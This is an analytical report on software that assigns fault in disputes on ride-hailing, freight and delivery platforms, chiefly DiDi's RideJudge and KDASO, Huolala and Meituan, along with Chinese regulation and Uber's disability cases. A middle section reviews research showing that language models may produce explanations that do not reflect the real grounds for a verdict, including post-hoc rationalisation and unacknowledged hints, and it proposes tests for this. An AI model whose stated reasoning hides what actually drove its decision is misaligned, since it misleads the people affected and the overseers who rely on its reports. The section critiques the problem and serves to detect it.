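DeepSeek-V3.1, a general text model, did better than RideJudge-8B on this set of drivers' cancellations, without special training and without seeing the map. Its figures are consistent with 16 malicious drivers caught and nine drivers wrongly accused, and its overall agreement with the annotators was 86%, against 84% for RideJudge-8B. On appeals, RideJudge-8B did much better, scoring 92% to DeepSeek's 58%. Training raised the score of RideJudge-8B's underlying model from about 40% to 92% on appeals and from 71% to 84% on cancellations.

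KDASO also judged intent poorly. When Cheng and colleagues tested it on disputed detours, about one in ten of its "bad faith" verdicts was correct, and it missed half of the drivers who had acted in bad faith. The other methods they tried were about as bad, which is unsurprising because a route does not show the driver's motive.

### KDASO against the system DiDi already had

Cheng and colleagues also compared KDASO with DiDi's online system, again on hard cases. The figures cover ordinary fault.

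| Dispute | DiDi's system: precision | DiDi's system: recall | KDASO: precision | KDASO: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver appeals | 91.68% | 81.66% | 87.98% | 78.54% |
| Cancelled by driver | 96.15% | 70.00% | 96.57% | 71.99% |
| Cancelled by passenger | 88.19% | 45.69% | 88.51% | 47.14% |
| Detours | 77.17% | 60.85% | 79.07% | 66.29% |
| Cancelled reservations | none | none | 81.88% | 63.05% |

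KDASO did worse than the existing system on appeals, by nearly four points of precision and three of recall. In their discussion of the comparison, Cheng and colleagues mention the three improvements but not this loss. Only the detour improvement is clearly larger than the margins of error, and even that is a little doubtful, because the detour figures for DiDi's system are identical, to the second decimal, to those for an academic method called NL2FOL elsewhere in the paper. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

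In the paper's main results, KDASO's precision on appeals is much lower, at 73.42%, with a recall of 87.38%. Cheng and colleagues say they used the latest available cases for the comparison with DiDi's system, but they don't explain the gap of almost 15 points between the two precision figures. The error rate may vary widely from one batch of appeals to another, in which case no single figure describes how reliable KDASO is.

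### Wrongful verdicts in 1,000 appeals

Precision is the share of fault verdicts that are correct. It does not give the chance that a driver who did nothing wrong will be blamed. Calculating that chance requires the number of drivers truly at fault, which Cheng and colleagues do not give, so the example here assumes that 600 of every 1,000 drivers who appeal were at fault and 400 were not.

DiDi's existing system has a recall of 81.66%, so it finds 490 of the 600 drivers at fault. Those 490 make up 91.68% of its "at fault" verdicts, so it issues about 534 in total. The other 44 verdicts wrongly blame 11% of the 400 blameless drivers. The table shows the same calculation for KDASO, and for an assumption that only 200 drivers are at fault.

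| | DiDi's system, 600 at fault | KDASO, 600 at fault | DiDi's system, 200 at fault | KDASO, 200 at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly found at fault | 490 | 471 | 163 | 157 |
| Missed faults | 110 | 129 | 37 | 43 |
| Wrongful verdicts | 44 | 64 | 15 | 21 |
| Blameless drivers | 400 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 11% | 16% | 2% | 3% |

Both shares are assumptions. The figure of 600 is close to the 57% that Wu and colleagues' results imply for the appeals they studied, but those appeals involved different orders.

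The columns for 200 probably make the software look better than it is, because they hold precision fixed while the number of innocent drivers doubles, and precision usually falls as that number rises. If DiDi's system still found 11% of blameless drivers at fault, it would wrongly blame 89 of the 800, and its precision would drop to about 65%. The 91.68% precision therefore applies only to appeals with much the same mix of guilt and innocence as the test set.

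These drivers have also already objected once. If software made the final decision, the 44 would have used the remedy DiDi offers and still lost.

### What counts as correct

In all these tests, "correct" means the software agreed with DiDi's own annotators. Cheng and colleagues write that the human experts' performance is proprietary, and they assume a score of 100%. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the annotators blame the wrong person, or how often two of them would disagree about the same order.

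Even a modest error rate among annotators could make software look more or less accurate than it is. Suppose the software agrees with them on 92 of 100 orders, each a choice between fault and no fault, and the annotators were wrong on five. If all five are among the eight disagreements, the software was right about them and its true accuracy is 97%. If all five are among the agreements, its true accuracy is 87%. The lower figure seems more realistic, since software trained on the annotators' verdicts will tend to repeat their mistakes. Drivers who accept wrongful verdicts without appealing may add to the problem, because nobody then has a reason to correct the labels.

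An annotator can also apply a bad rule correctly. If DiDi's rules ignore a valid excuse, software that also ignores it is scored as correct. The scores measure how consistently the software applies DiDi's policy. That consistency has some value to drivers, but the scores can't show that the policy is fair.

Wu and colleagues removed ambiguous orders from the worked examples used for training, but don't say whether they also removed them from the tests. If they did, the software would do worse in real use than in the tests, because real orders include ambiguous ones. Neither paper reports how often the software declines to give a verdict because the evidence is too weak, though declining is arguably the most useful thing it could do when a penalty is at stake.

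### Whether an explanation gives the model's real grounds

Older adjudication software returned only a label. RideJudge and KDASO also generate an explanation, which Wu and colleagues present as an important advantage. A driver who reads "the car never stopped at the pickup point" at least has a specific claim to dispute. But a language model can generate a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the verdict.

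Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for a faithful explanation. Each stated step must matter, so that reversing it could change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning. The explanation must include every critical factor, and its steps must meet the relevant standards, such as logic or law. Suppose software blames the passenger at the railway station and writes that the driver waited six minutes. If her profile, which is also in the file, was critical to the decision, the explanation may be true but still unfaithful.

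The usual test is to plant a hint and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 language models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. When models switched to the suggested answer, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases on average. For QwQ-32B the figure was 56.3%, the second lowest. That model wrote RideJudge's training explanations, and Cheng and colleagues used it to run KDASO in most of their tests.

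The result doesn't transfer directly to ride disputes, because exam questions with planted hints are artificial. A second way of scoring the same answers also put QwQ-32B at 66.5%, and Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The gap between the models' working notes and their final answers may matter more to drivers than the average. In Young's study, a rough keyword count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the notes but only 28.6% of the final answers. If a platform sends drivers only the final text, that text may omit a factor that the notes mention.

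RideJudge's training gives further reason for doubt, because the models that wrote and condensed its worked examples had to match the human verdict. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in general in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, and found that a model that can see the answer tends to justify it instead of working it out. A second model trained on such text picks up the direct, confident style of someone who already knows the answer, and does badly on unfamiliar problems. Telling the first model to keep the answer out of its reasoning made the text depend more on the answer.

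Wu and colleagues' method partly protects against this. The instructions for the model that examined the map did not include the verdict, so its statements about where the car went may be more independent than the argument built on them, although the questions could still be leading. RideJudge also had to work without the answer in its last stage of training, which raised its accuracy on appeals from 69% to 92%. But that stage rewarded only the right verdict and format, so a false explanation did not reduce the reward.

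Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether rewards of this kind make models more likely to cite the sources they used. They compared a model that answers questions from retrieved passages with three versions trained further by rewarding correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven pointed to a passage the model had not used, and the extra training did not reduce the rate. The rule cited in a ride-dispute verdict could have the same problem. KDASO's instructions require the model to copy the rule's name word for word, so a driver can look it up, but the model may have chosen the rule after settling on the verdict.

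KDASO has a different weakness, because it rewrites rules until the model's reasoning resembles a human expert's. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) criticises existing training methods for fitting explanations to an outside standard, when faithfulness depends on what drives the particular model's decisions. By that argument, an explanation that reads like an expert's is rather weak evidence of how the model makes its decisions.

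In favour of written reasoning, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. That may well be true of ride disputes, where the model has to combine times, distances, messages and exceptions. When Wu and colleagues replaced ordinary training examples with their structured ones, accuracy on appeals rose by five points and the software found many more malicious drivers, so the reasoning seems to help. It may help less in easy cases. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, on some tasks, a simple probe can read the final answer from a model's internal state before the model has written any reasoning. A dispute over a driver who cancelled 5 km away might be such a case.

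DiDi could test whether its models' explanations give the real reasons for their verdicts. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor an explanation presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If the explanation for a verdict is that the driver failed to send a message, engineers can add a message to the record and run the case again. They can also change something the explanation never mentions, such as the driver's profile. If the verdict changes in this second test, it depended on something the explanation left out. Neither DiDi paper reports a test of this kind.

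An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict, may still help a driver appeal that verdict. The driver can check whether the stated facts are true and whether the cited rule covers them, so the explanation would be useful if DiDi committed to cancelling any verdict whose stated reasons fail. But it would not help anyone discover that the software treats, say, new drivers more harshly, because that reason would never appear in the text and can only be found by testing across many orders.

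### Excuses that a driver has to raise and prove

An accurate explanation is little use if the software never checked the driver's excuse. It checks for some problems only if the driver mentions them: no-stopping zones, breakdowns, accidents, government enforcement, impassable roads, the driver's health and a flat battery in an electric car. It has to check every other scenario regardless.

The requirement is sensible for some of these excuses. DiDi cannot know that a driver felt ill unless the driver says so, and an excuse recorded at the time is more credible than one first raised after the penalty. The requirement makes less sense for a no-stopping zone, which is on the platform's own map, or for a road closure that the navigation service already shows. A driver who has just had a crash may have the best excuse and also be the least likely to think of reporting it. Cheng and colleagues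 do not say whether a driver can raise an excuse for the first time on appeal.

A driver may be found at fault even after mentioning the excuse. In one of the cases Cheng and colleagues constructed, a driver cancels because of a flat tyre and sends photographs of the puncture. The driver takes no other orders for some time afterwards and has not reported an unusual number of breakdowns. A general language model clears the driver, but their method, KDASO, finds the driver at fault. They present this as a mistake that KDASO introduced.

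KDASO's verdict is based mainly on the lack of a timestamp in the photographs' EXIF data, the information a camera stores inside an image file. Many apps strip this data when they send a picture, so its absence is weak evidence of dishonesty. The verdict is also based on the car never reaching the pickup point, but a flat tyre would explain that. The last reason given is that the route shows no stop at the scene and no trip to a repair shop. But Wu and colleagues write that a cancellation ends the recording of an order, so if the driver cancelled promptly, a later trip to a repair shop could not appear in that record.

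A companion example supports strictness. Another driver reports a breakdown and sends authentic-looking photographs, and the general model clears the driver. KDASO classifies the report as false, and its explanation cites the driver's repeated breakdown reports and a new order completed soon after this one. A platform that accepted any photograph of a damaged car would encourage false reports.

But the signs that exposed the false report were the later trip and the history of similar claims, and both favoured the driver with the flat tyre. A better rule would give those signs more weight than a missing timestamp. DiDi could also hold the penalty for two days and ask for a repair receipt, which an honest driver can often supply and a dishonest one would have to forge. In the case as constructed, the driver gets no such chance and is found at fault because proof is missing.

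### DiDi's safeguards, and what it has published about them

The results for DiDi's existing system mostly fit its policy of favoring precision over recall. When passengers cancelled, for example, 88% of its "at fault" verdicts were right, but it missed more than half of the at-fault drivers.

In one experiment on appeals, Cheng and colleagues raised KDASO's threshold for resemblance to an expert's reasoning from 0.8 to 0.9. Precision rose from 62% to 72%, but recall fell from 88% to 69%, and they kept the threshold at 0.8. They also write that the priority is reversed for severe violations, where the experts would rather accept some wrongful verdicts than miss a case. That may suit a short suspension, but it would be much harder to defend if it weakened protection against a "malicious" label that ends someone's work on the app.

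Cheng and colleagues list public notice of new rules, several channels of appeal that trigger manual review, and the use of appeal results to improve the rules. Manual review is probably the most valuable of these, because a person could accept a repair receipt that the software never saw. They don't report how many drivers appeal, how long a review takes, how often it changes the verdict, or whether the reviewer sees the software's explanation first. A fluent explanation could sway a tired reviewer, in which case the manual check would add little. Public notice would help most if it told drivers what proof to collect, such as a photograph with its timestamp intact.

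Cheng and colleagues say that DiDi tests for unequal effects on different groups using statistical parity and equality of opportunity, but they define neither measure. Statistical parity means that the software finds the same share of each group at fault. Equality of opportunity usually means that people who deserve the good outcome are equally likely to get it, whatever their group. Here the good outcome is being cleared, so the false positive rate, the share of blameless drivers found at fault, should be the same in every group.

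Statistical parity and equality of opportunity can conflict. Imagine 1,000 disputed orders from local drivers, who were at fault in 100, and 1,000 from drivers new to the city, who were at fault in 200 because they know the streets less well. The software could satisfy statistical parity by blaming the driver in 150 orders from each group, but it would then wrongly blame locals in at least 50 orders and wrongly clear newcomers in at least 50. Equality of opportunity requires the software to clear drivers who were not at fault at the same rate in both groups. If that rate were 95%, it would wrongly blame locals in 45 orders and newcomers in 40. Equality of opportunity seems the better measure for penalties.

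What DiDi's equality of opportunity test measures depends on which result it counts as positive. Both papers count "at fault" as positive when they compute precision and recall. If the fairness test does the same, it compares recall, the share of guilty drivers caught in each group. Software could pass that test while blaming innocent newcomers twice as often as innocent locals.

Neither paper reports which groups DiDi compares, how large a gap it tolerates or the results of any tests. The nearest published result is a chart in Wu and colleagues' paper showing that RideJudge's accuracy stayed high on 5,000 appeals from ten large Chinese cities. The chart compares cities rather than types of driver, and it does not separate wrongful verdicts from missed faults.

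Even a full set of results would be affected by the problem with the labels. Testing for equality of opportunity requires knowing who was blameless, and that information comes from DiDi's annotators. If they tend to disbelieve drivers who write poor Mandarin, many blameless drivers in that group will be labelled at fault, and the software can reproduce the bias and still pass the test. Statistical parity does not use the labels, so it could show that the group is blamed more often, but not whether it is at fault more often. To find that out, someone outside DiDi would have to judge a sample of orders from each group without seeing the original verdicts.

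## Penalties and exemptions at Chinese delivery and freight platforms

DiDi's researchers published enough test results for outsiders to estimate how often their software assigns fault to the wrong person. Huolala, a Chinese company whose app matches customers with vans and trucks, has explained how its software assigns fault but not how often it is wrong. Huolala reported more than 779 million completed orders worldwide in 2024 and a 69.8% share of the mainland Chinese market in a draft document for a Hong Kong share listing (貨拉拉, 2025). With that market share, a driver in a dispute with Huolala has few comparable apps to turn to.

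### A surcharge for a tailboard

A summary of Huolala Tech's *How Large Language Models Automate Order Cancellation Responsibility at HuoLala*, an undated engineering post, begins with a dispute over a tailboard, the lifting platform at the back of a truck. A customer asks for a truck that has one, and a driver accepts the order. The driver then demands another 100 yuan (about $14) for the tailboard, the customer refuses, and the job falls through. Huolala has hundreds of detailed rules for deciding who was responsible. Its software works in four steps:

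1. It turns the evidence into text, including phone calls, chat messages, photos of the loading, the route, the fees and the truck's equipment.
2. A search model picks out the rules that best match this text.
3. A second search model finds similar past cancellations, each with a note on which rule applied and why.
4. A language model reads all of this, summarises why the order failed, analyses which rules fit and assigns responsibility.

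In the tailboard case, the order record would show that the customer asked for the tailboard before the driver accepted, and the call transcript would show that the driver raised the price afterwards. The engineers do not say who is at fault, but presumably it is the driver. If the customer had added the tailboard after the driver accepted, the same call would be evidence in the driver's favour.

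The design is close to DiDi's, except that Huolala makes heavy use of recorded calls. These are good evidence in price disputes, where the offence is what the driver said, but they are easy to mishear. Huolala's engineers say they still need to improve speech recognition and close the gap between the model's performance and that of human reviewers. Cases are harder when a customer and driver haggle over a fee for carrying goods indoors. The software then has to check the proposed fee against Huolala's price standards, which depend on the item's type and weight, the carrying distance and the floor.

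The software issues a result directly when it has high confidence in which rule applies, and staff review the rest. This saves labour, but it protects drivers only if the software's wrong results tend to have low confidence. Suppose confidence is high for 80,000 of 100,000 cancellations, and 3% of those results are wrong. Staff would not review those 2,400 wrong verdicts unless somebody complained. Huolala's engineers publish no real figures of this kind.

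In May 2026, after six meetings with drivers, Huolala also softened two of the deductions from the "behaviour points" score it keeps for each driver (古, 2026, *货拉拉采纳司机恳谈会建议 放宽行为分规则容错空间*). Drivers accept more than 100,000 orders a month by mistake, often because they confuse a reserved job with an immediate one or overlook the customer's notes. Huolala now deducts two points for each mistake instead of five. It also sorted improper charges into minor, ordinary and serious categories. Asking for an improper surcharge without getting it is now minor, which probably covers the tailboard driver. A driver who carries the goods in and only then mentions a fee loses two points instead of five.

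Lighter deductions reduce the harm from each wrongful verdict, though they don't make verdicts more accurate. Reducing that harm may be easier than improving accuracy when the software has to interpret a noisy phone call.

### Cancelling a load of fireworks

Penalising cancellations encourages drivers who discover dangerous cargo to carry it when they should refuse. Huolala released an "AI Safety and Accountability Algorithm" on 4 November 2025 to address this, according to Deep News' *Algorithm Negotiations Safeguard Safety and Fairness for Gig Workers* (2025). The software checks for dangerous goods, unauthorised passengers, overloading and driver fatigue, and can send an alert or cancel the order. After a cancellation, it compares the record with Huolala's rules and often clears the driver if the cargo was prohibited.

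Deep News reports that Mr Zhang, a truck driver from Hebei province, accepted an order without knowing what the cargo was. He uploaded photos of the loading and found that he was carrying fireworks. The system flagged the shipment, he spoke to the customer and cancelled, and the software ruled that he was not at fault. In earlier years he would have had to defend himself by submitting photos and videos and waiting for staff to review them. In this case, the decisive photo was one he had already uploaded as a routine part of loading.

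Zhang's case dates from 27 October, eight days before the release, so Huolala may have been running the system before announcing it in November. The start date affects how to read the article's main statistic, a 30% fall in daily cases of hazardous shipments and unauthorised passengers "since implementation". Deep News, whose article appeared on 12 November, gives no source or baseline for the figure. If the count began on 4 November, it covers about a week. Recorded cases could also have fallen because customers had learned to hide cargo from the camera. Even a real fall would be evidence about safety, and wouldn't show how often the software correctly clears drivers or mistakes legal cargo for fireworks.

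### Meituan's move from fines to points

The OECD's *AI Delivery Algorithms Cause Harm to Chinese Food Couriers* (2021) reported that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, and its rival Ele.me automatically penalised riders for lateness, sometimes because of a system glitch. Riders drove dangerously to avoid the penalties.

Meituan dropped these fines in stages, according to 赵 (2026) in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, published in the *National Business Daily*. In 2022 the company began replacing fines with a "service star" rating for its dedicated riders, who work for a fixed delivery team. For crowdsourced riders, who choose when to log in, the change began in December 2024 with a trial in the city of Quanzhou that deducted points for late orders and added points for punctual ones. In early 2025 Meituan introduced a points card modelled on the driving licence. Riders whose scores fall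 too low after repeated lateness must take training or temporarily stop receiving orders.

Sources disagree on when the fines ended. A Meituan manager quoted in a state radio report, 中国宁波网's *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？* (2026), said the change was fully implemented in the third quarter of 2025. But in late August of that year Meituan announced that it would finish by December, and in November Deep News still described a trial in some 30 cities. The later date seems more likely. The reports of November 2026 agree that the new system covers the whole country.

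Points can still cost a rider money. Crowdsourced riders at Taobao Shangou, Alibaba's delivery service, start from 70 points, earn a bonus above 75 and lose up to two points for each late order (陆 and 陈, 2026, *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了*). One late order can therefore take a rider from 76 points to 74 and cancel the bonus.

The larger risk for Meituan riders is the pause in orders. In a hypothetical case, a rider who earns 300 yuan a day would lose 600 yuan in a two-day pause, as much as 120 fines of five yuan. Most riders are probably better off, since an occasional late order now costs them nothing directly, but the few whose scores fall too low face a heavier penalty than any single fine. Each wrongly recorded delay also matters more as a rider gets closer to the limit.

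### Delays that need no appeal

Meituan's software now adds delivery time automatically in more than 30 situations, such as when a restaurant is slow or a customer doesn't answer. If a meal is due at 12:30 but the restaurant hands it over 12 minutes late, the software moves the deadline to 12:42. A rider who arrives at 12:40 is then on time, so there is no fault to determine or appeal. Meituan is also extending a trial that stops the clock at red lights. Ele.me's software requests an exemption on the rider's behalf when a restaurant is behind with its orders.

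A Meituan rider can have a bad review removed if one of these problems caused it, but the rider has to report the problem as it happens. That is reasonable for a blocked road, but a rider carrying three meals upstairs may not stop to fill in a form.

The exemption depends on accurate records. If a restaurant marks a meal as ready while it is still cooking, the software will attribute the delay to the rider. Zhang Chenggang, a labour scholar at the Capital University of Economics and Business, has therefore suggested that platforms get better at estimating how long restaurants take and at recognising traffic.

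Some problems are not on any list of exemptions. *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026), from the magazine *Caijing*, describes a rider in Henan province who arrived at a restaurant that was open to diners but refusing delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and his platform, which the magazine does not name, fined him 50 yuan. He appealed and explained what had happened, but the platform rejected the appeal because his evidence did not show the merchant's details.

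The platform knew which restaurant it had sent the rider to, and his phone's location could have shown that he went there. A call to the restaurant would have settled the rest. The platform could check all this more easily than the rider could, but he had to prove it with a photo he hadn't known he would need. Other riders told the magazine that appeals seldom succeed, even after a traffic accident.

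Meituan does not appear to publish how many riders appeal or how many win, so it is unclear whether such rejections are common there. A success rate alone would not show this, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, as Powell noted in *Mathews*.

### Who has to prove what

A rider who earns 30 yuan an hour and spends 20 minutes on an appeal gives up 10 yuan in earnings, so contesting a 50-yuan fine is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 20%. Contesting a five-yuan deduction loses the rider money even if the appeal succeeds. A platform could therefore wrongly deduct small sums for years and receive very few appeals.

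The table compares the two methods for 1,000 late deliveries, again with invented figures. In 600 of them, the cause was outside the rider's control. Automatic exemption correctly excuses 80% of those 600 and mistakenly excuses 10% of the other 400. Without it, the platform penalises every rider first. Riders who were not at fault then appeal in 30% of cases and win half of those appeals, while riders at fault appeal in 10% of cases and win a quarter.

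| | Appeals only | Automatic exemption only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blameless riders still penalised | 510 | 120 | 102 |
| Riders at fault but excused | 10 | 40 | 49 |

The automatic method does so well because it reaches the 420 blameless riders who would never have appealed. On these assumptions, it leaves fewer wrongful penalties than appeals do if it recognises more than 15% of the excusable delays. It also excuses more riders who really were slow, but that seems a minor problem when the penalty is for a late meal. It would be more serious if the platform then charged the restaurant for the delay.

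Adding appeals to automatic exemption helps only 18 more riders in this example, but a platform would still be wrong to neglect appeals. The riders left after automatic exemption have unusual problems, like the one in Henan, which software that checks a fixed list will always miss. Automation bias may also make reviewers harder to persuade.

### Algorithm negotiation

Huolala and Meituan both link their changes to "algorithm negotiation", in which a platform discusses its rules and software with its workers' representatives. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the only national union federation that Chinese law permits, organises the talks. *18家重点平台企业全部完成协商签订协议* (法治日报 [*Legal Daily*], 2026) reports that by 10 November 2026, 18 platforms in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and parcels had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. The federation held 68 meetings to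 gather complaints beforehand.

The workers' side in the consultation meetings must have at least five representatives. According to an earlier *Legal Daily* (法治日报) report, *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026), the platform's own union chooses them under the guidance of a local or industry union. Workers can nominate themselves, or a union branch can recommend them. The union considers their moral and political character, type of work, length of service, sex and region, and prefers people who have worked steadily for a long time. The core topics of the meetings are order allocation, pay and commission, hours and rest, time estimates and routes, and rewards and penalties.

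This procedure gives riders a voice, but it probably favours those on good terms with the platform. A rider whose account Meituan has just suspended is unlikely to count as a "stable and active" worker. Yan Tian, a law scholar at Peking University, is more positive in 陆 and 陈's report. He credits industry unions with overcoming the difficulty of organising scattered workers inside a single company, and he values informal meetings that ordinary workers and scholars can join.

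Several of the results concern fault and appeals. Meituan and Taobao Shangou agreed to end deductions for lateness. The parcel company ZTO set up a procedure to identify and review malicious complaints, and T3, a ride-hailing firm, promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours. SF, another parcel company, will announce major changes to pay, dispatch or assessment rules 30 days ahead. It is hard to know how much the talks achieved. Meituan had been phasing out fines since 2022, so its 2026 agreement partly formalized an earlier decision, although a signed promise is harder to withdraw.

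It is also unclear how binding the agreements are. Yan regards them as a flexible supplement to legal protection, meant to prevent disputes rather than win lawsuits. A collective contract is enforceable under Chinese labour law, but most riders are not legally employees, and the published accounts mention no penalty for a platform that breaks an agreement. 孙 (2026) argues in *让外卖员们不再为算法所困*, a commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, that workers will benefit only once supervision makes the terms enforceable and checkable. 赵 likewise describes earlier reforms as "soft constraints" that varied from city to city.

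The federation set up an expert committee on 2 December 2026 to support this work. Its 49 members include experienced platform workers, lawyers, academics and union officials, according to 法治日报's *全国总工会成立平台劳动规则和算法协商专家委员会* (2026). The workers' tasks include collecting opinions and monitoring whether platforms do what they agreed to do. The committee studies algorithms and gives advice, but it does not decide whether a particular rider was at fault.

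A lay panel would have riders or customers vote on individual disputes. Riders know which shopping centre has a broken lift, and a panel of them might well have believed the man in Henan. But they might also sympathise too readily with a colleague in a dispute with a customer, so a mixed panel of riders and customers would be fairer. The panel would need the platform's records to avoid guessing, and its decisions would count as external review only if they bound the platform.

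### Chinese rules on penalties in 2026

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in effect since March 2022, require companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set rewards and penalties. They also require an accessible channel for appeals. The wording is broad enough that a platform can comply with much of it while rejecting nearly every appeal.

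A newer regulation, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), governs how platforms write and change their rules. The market regulator issued it jointly with the internet regulator, and it has been in force since 1 February 2026. It covers service agreements and the rules for transactions and disputes, and requires platforms to make and apply them openly, fairly and impartially. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Supervision and Management Measures for Online Trading Platforms*, platforms must display rules prominently, consult the public, publish changes in advance and allow a transition period when a change significantly affects users' rights. The regulation protects the parties to online transactions. These plainly include customers and merchants, but it is less clear whether the regulation covers the rules for penalising the riders who carry goods between them.

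Most of the other documents concerning workers are guidance. The labour ministry published guidelines in February 2024, partly in response to opaque platform rules, according to Xinhua's *China publishes guidelines to better protect rights of workers in platform economy* (2024). The union federation and its partners issued trial guidelines for algorithm negotiation in March 2026. In April, the central offices of the Communist Party and the government called for tighter oversight of algorithms, according to MLex's *China targets platform algorithms, unfair commissions to boost gig worker protections* (2026).

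The labour ministry proposed stronger rules on 8 October 2026, in a draft regulation of 54 articles on the rights of platform workers. It was still a draft when public comment closed on 8 November. *外卖员、主播等权益新规* (易, 2026) sets out the parts on penalties. Platforms would be barred from abusing fines, downgrades or account bans. A person would have to review the facts and the grounds before a platform stopped a worker's orders, banned an account or demanded a large sum in compensation. In a major emergency involving public safety or the public interest, software could act first, with prompt human review afterwards. If a worker objected to a decision on pay, assessment or a ban, a person would have to answer within 48 hours and correct any mistake.

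The draft would also bar platforms from basing general targets on markedly abnormal data or on data from rule-breaking (刘, 2026, *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？*). If some riders reach a building in 18 minutes by running red lights, the platform could not make 18 minutes the standard for everyone.

When a low score on Meituan's points card leads to a pause in orders, the platform has arguably "stopped" the rider's orders, so a person would have to review the case first. To find a mistake, the reviewer would have to look at the late orders that produced the score, not just confirm that the score is below the limit.

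The 50-yuan fine in Henan would probably be too small to require human review beforehand. The rider could still demand a human answer within 48 hours, but the reviewer could repeat the same objection about missing merchant details, since the draft does not specify what proof is enough. Scholars quoted by 刘 want clearer standards for delays and cancellations that are not the worker's fault, and an easier way to correct errors.

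A rider who loses the internal appeal could go to mediation, complain to a government department, or apply for arbitration and sue, according to Xinhua's *新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切* (张, 2026). The rider could name both the platform and the contractor that manages its riders, which would stop each from blaming the other. Some of these routes already exist. In the far north-east, 大兴安岭地区人力资源和社会保障局's *关于成立大兴安岭地区新就业形态劳动纠纷一站式调解中心的通知* (2024) established a mediation centre that accepts disputes over rewards and penalties. Mediation there is voluntary, so a platform can refuse to settle.

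## Passengers and customers charged or banned by automatic decision

Platforms also find passengers at fault, and passengers often learn of it from a charge on their card. Most of these charges are small. Passengers pay a no-show fee if they don't appear at the pickup point, may pay by the minute if they board slowly, and pay for cleaning if they leave a mess. A refused refund or a closed account can cost them much more.

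### The rules at Uber, Lyft and DiDi

According to Uber's help page *Am I charged for canceling?*, an UberX driver can cancel after waiting seven minutes at the pickup point, and the passenger may be charged a fee. The wait is two minutes for a shared ride and 15 for Uber Black. Uber promises to show passengers the exact fee before they confirm a cancellation, but this can't help passengers who miss the pickup, because the driver cancels those rides.

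A second help page, Uber's *Cómo revisar un precio de cancelación*, rules out a cancellation fee if Uber detects that the driver made no progress towards the pickup point or was at least five minutes late. Uber acknowledges that the waiting clock starts when GPS places the car at the pickup point, which may not match its real position. It also waives the fee for a few randomly chosen cancellations as an experiment, so passengers with identical records may be charged differently.

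Lyft's terms are vaguer. In July, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, recorded a damage fee of up to $250. ConductAtlas reads the terms as giving passengers no contractual way to get a refund, leaving them to ask Lyft's Help Center. The table adds details from Ridesharing Driver, an independent guide.

| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation or no-show | Exact fee shown before a passenger confirms a cancellation | Terms warn that a fee may apply "in certain cases" |
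| Waiting | Rate varies by place; no waiting fee on top of a cancellation fee | About 30 to 50 cents a minute after two minutes |
| Cleaning or damage | Email after the driver's claim; up to $150 for cleaning | Usually $20 to $150; the terms allow up to $250 |
| Where to dispute it | Refund form for cancellation fees; "Get trip help" on the receipt for cleaning fees | "Ride history", then the ride, "Help" and "Dispute ride fare or charges" |

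In Australia, DiDi's page *I was charged a Cleaning Fee by the driver* promises the passenger "details" of the fee and a chance to appeal. Neither that page nor Uber's cancellation pages promise access to the driver's photographs or the GPS trace.

### Uber's waiting fees and disabled passengers

Passengers can be charged automatically for delays that are not their fault, even when the timer is accurate. In April 2016 Uber began charging for waiting time from two minutes after the car arrived until the trip began. A passenger who has to fold a wheelchair, or a blind passenger who has to find the car, may need longer. The Justice Department sued Uber in November 2021 under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), alleging that Uber charged such passengers even when it knew their disability had caused the delay.

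Uber settled in July 2022, after a judge had refused to dismiss the case. It agreed to:

- credit more than 65,000 passengers with double the waiting fees they had ever paid;
- pay $1,738,500 to more than 1,000 passengers who had complained to Uber;
- pay $500,000 to other people whom the department identified;
- waive the fee, for the two years of the agreement, for anyone who certified that they or a frequent companion needed more time because of a disability, and make refunds easy for those without a waiver.

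An internal appeal about the facts would not have helped most of these passengers, because they had taken more than two minutes and needed a different rule. The waiver also spared them from explaining their disability after every ride.

### When a refused ride looks like a no-show

The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a second case against Uber that September, alleges that drivers refuse passengers with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, and that some of those passengers paid for rides they didn't get. Linda MacLeod, who is blind, was leaving a conference in Washington in March 2025 when a driver refused her dog and left without cancelling. She had to cancel the ride herself, and Uber charged her $5. Another passenger, Ryan Honick, reported a driver who told him that he regularly claims such passengers are absent. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are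 true.

In a hypothetical example, a blind woman orders an UberX and messages the driver that she has a guide dog. He arrives at 9:05, tells her he doesn't take dogs, and parks ten metres further on. At 9:12 he cancels and selects "passenger did not appear". The log shows a punctual arrival, a seven-minute wait and no trip. A system that relies only on the timer finds her at fault and charges her the fee.

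If a driver reaches the pickup point and then drives away without cancelling, the passenger has to cancel, and a simple rule charges her for doing so. Uber's exception for drivers who make no progress may not apply, since the driver did reach the pickup point. Software can also miss the driver's fault when the passenger cancels, as DiDi's existing system did in more than half of such cases.

Other data could separate the two situations, though each kind has a weakness.

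| Data | Real no-show | Refusal | Weakness |
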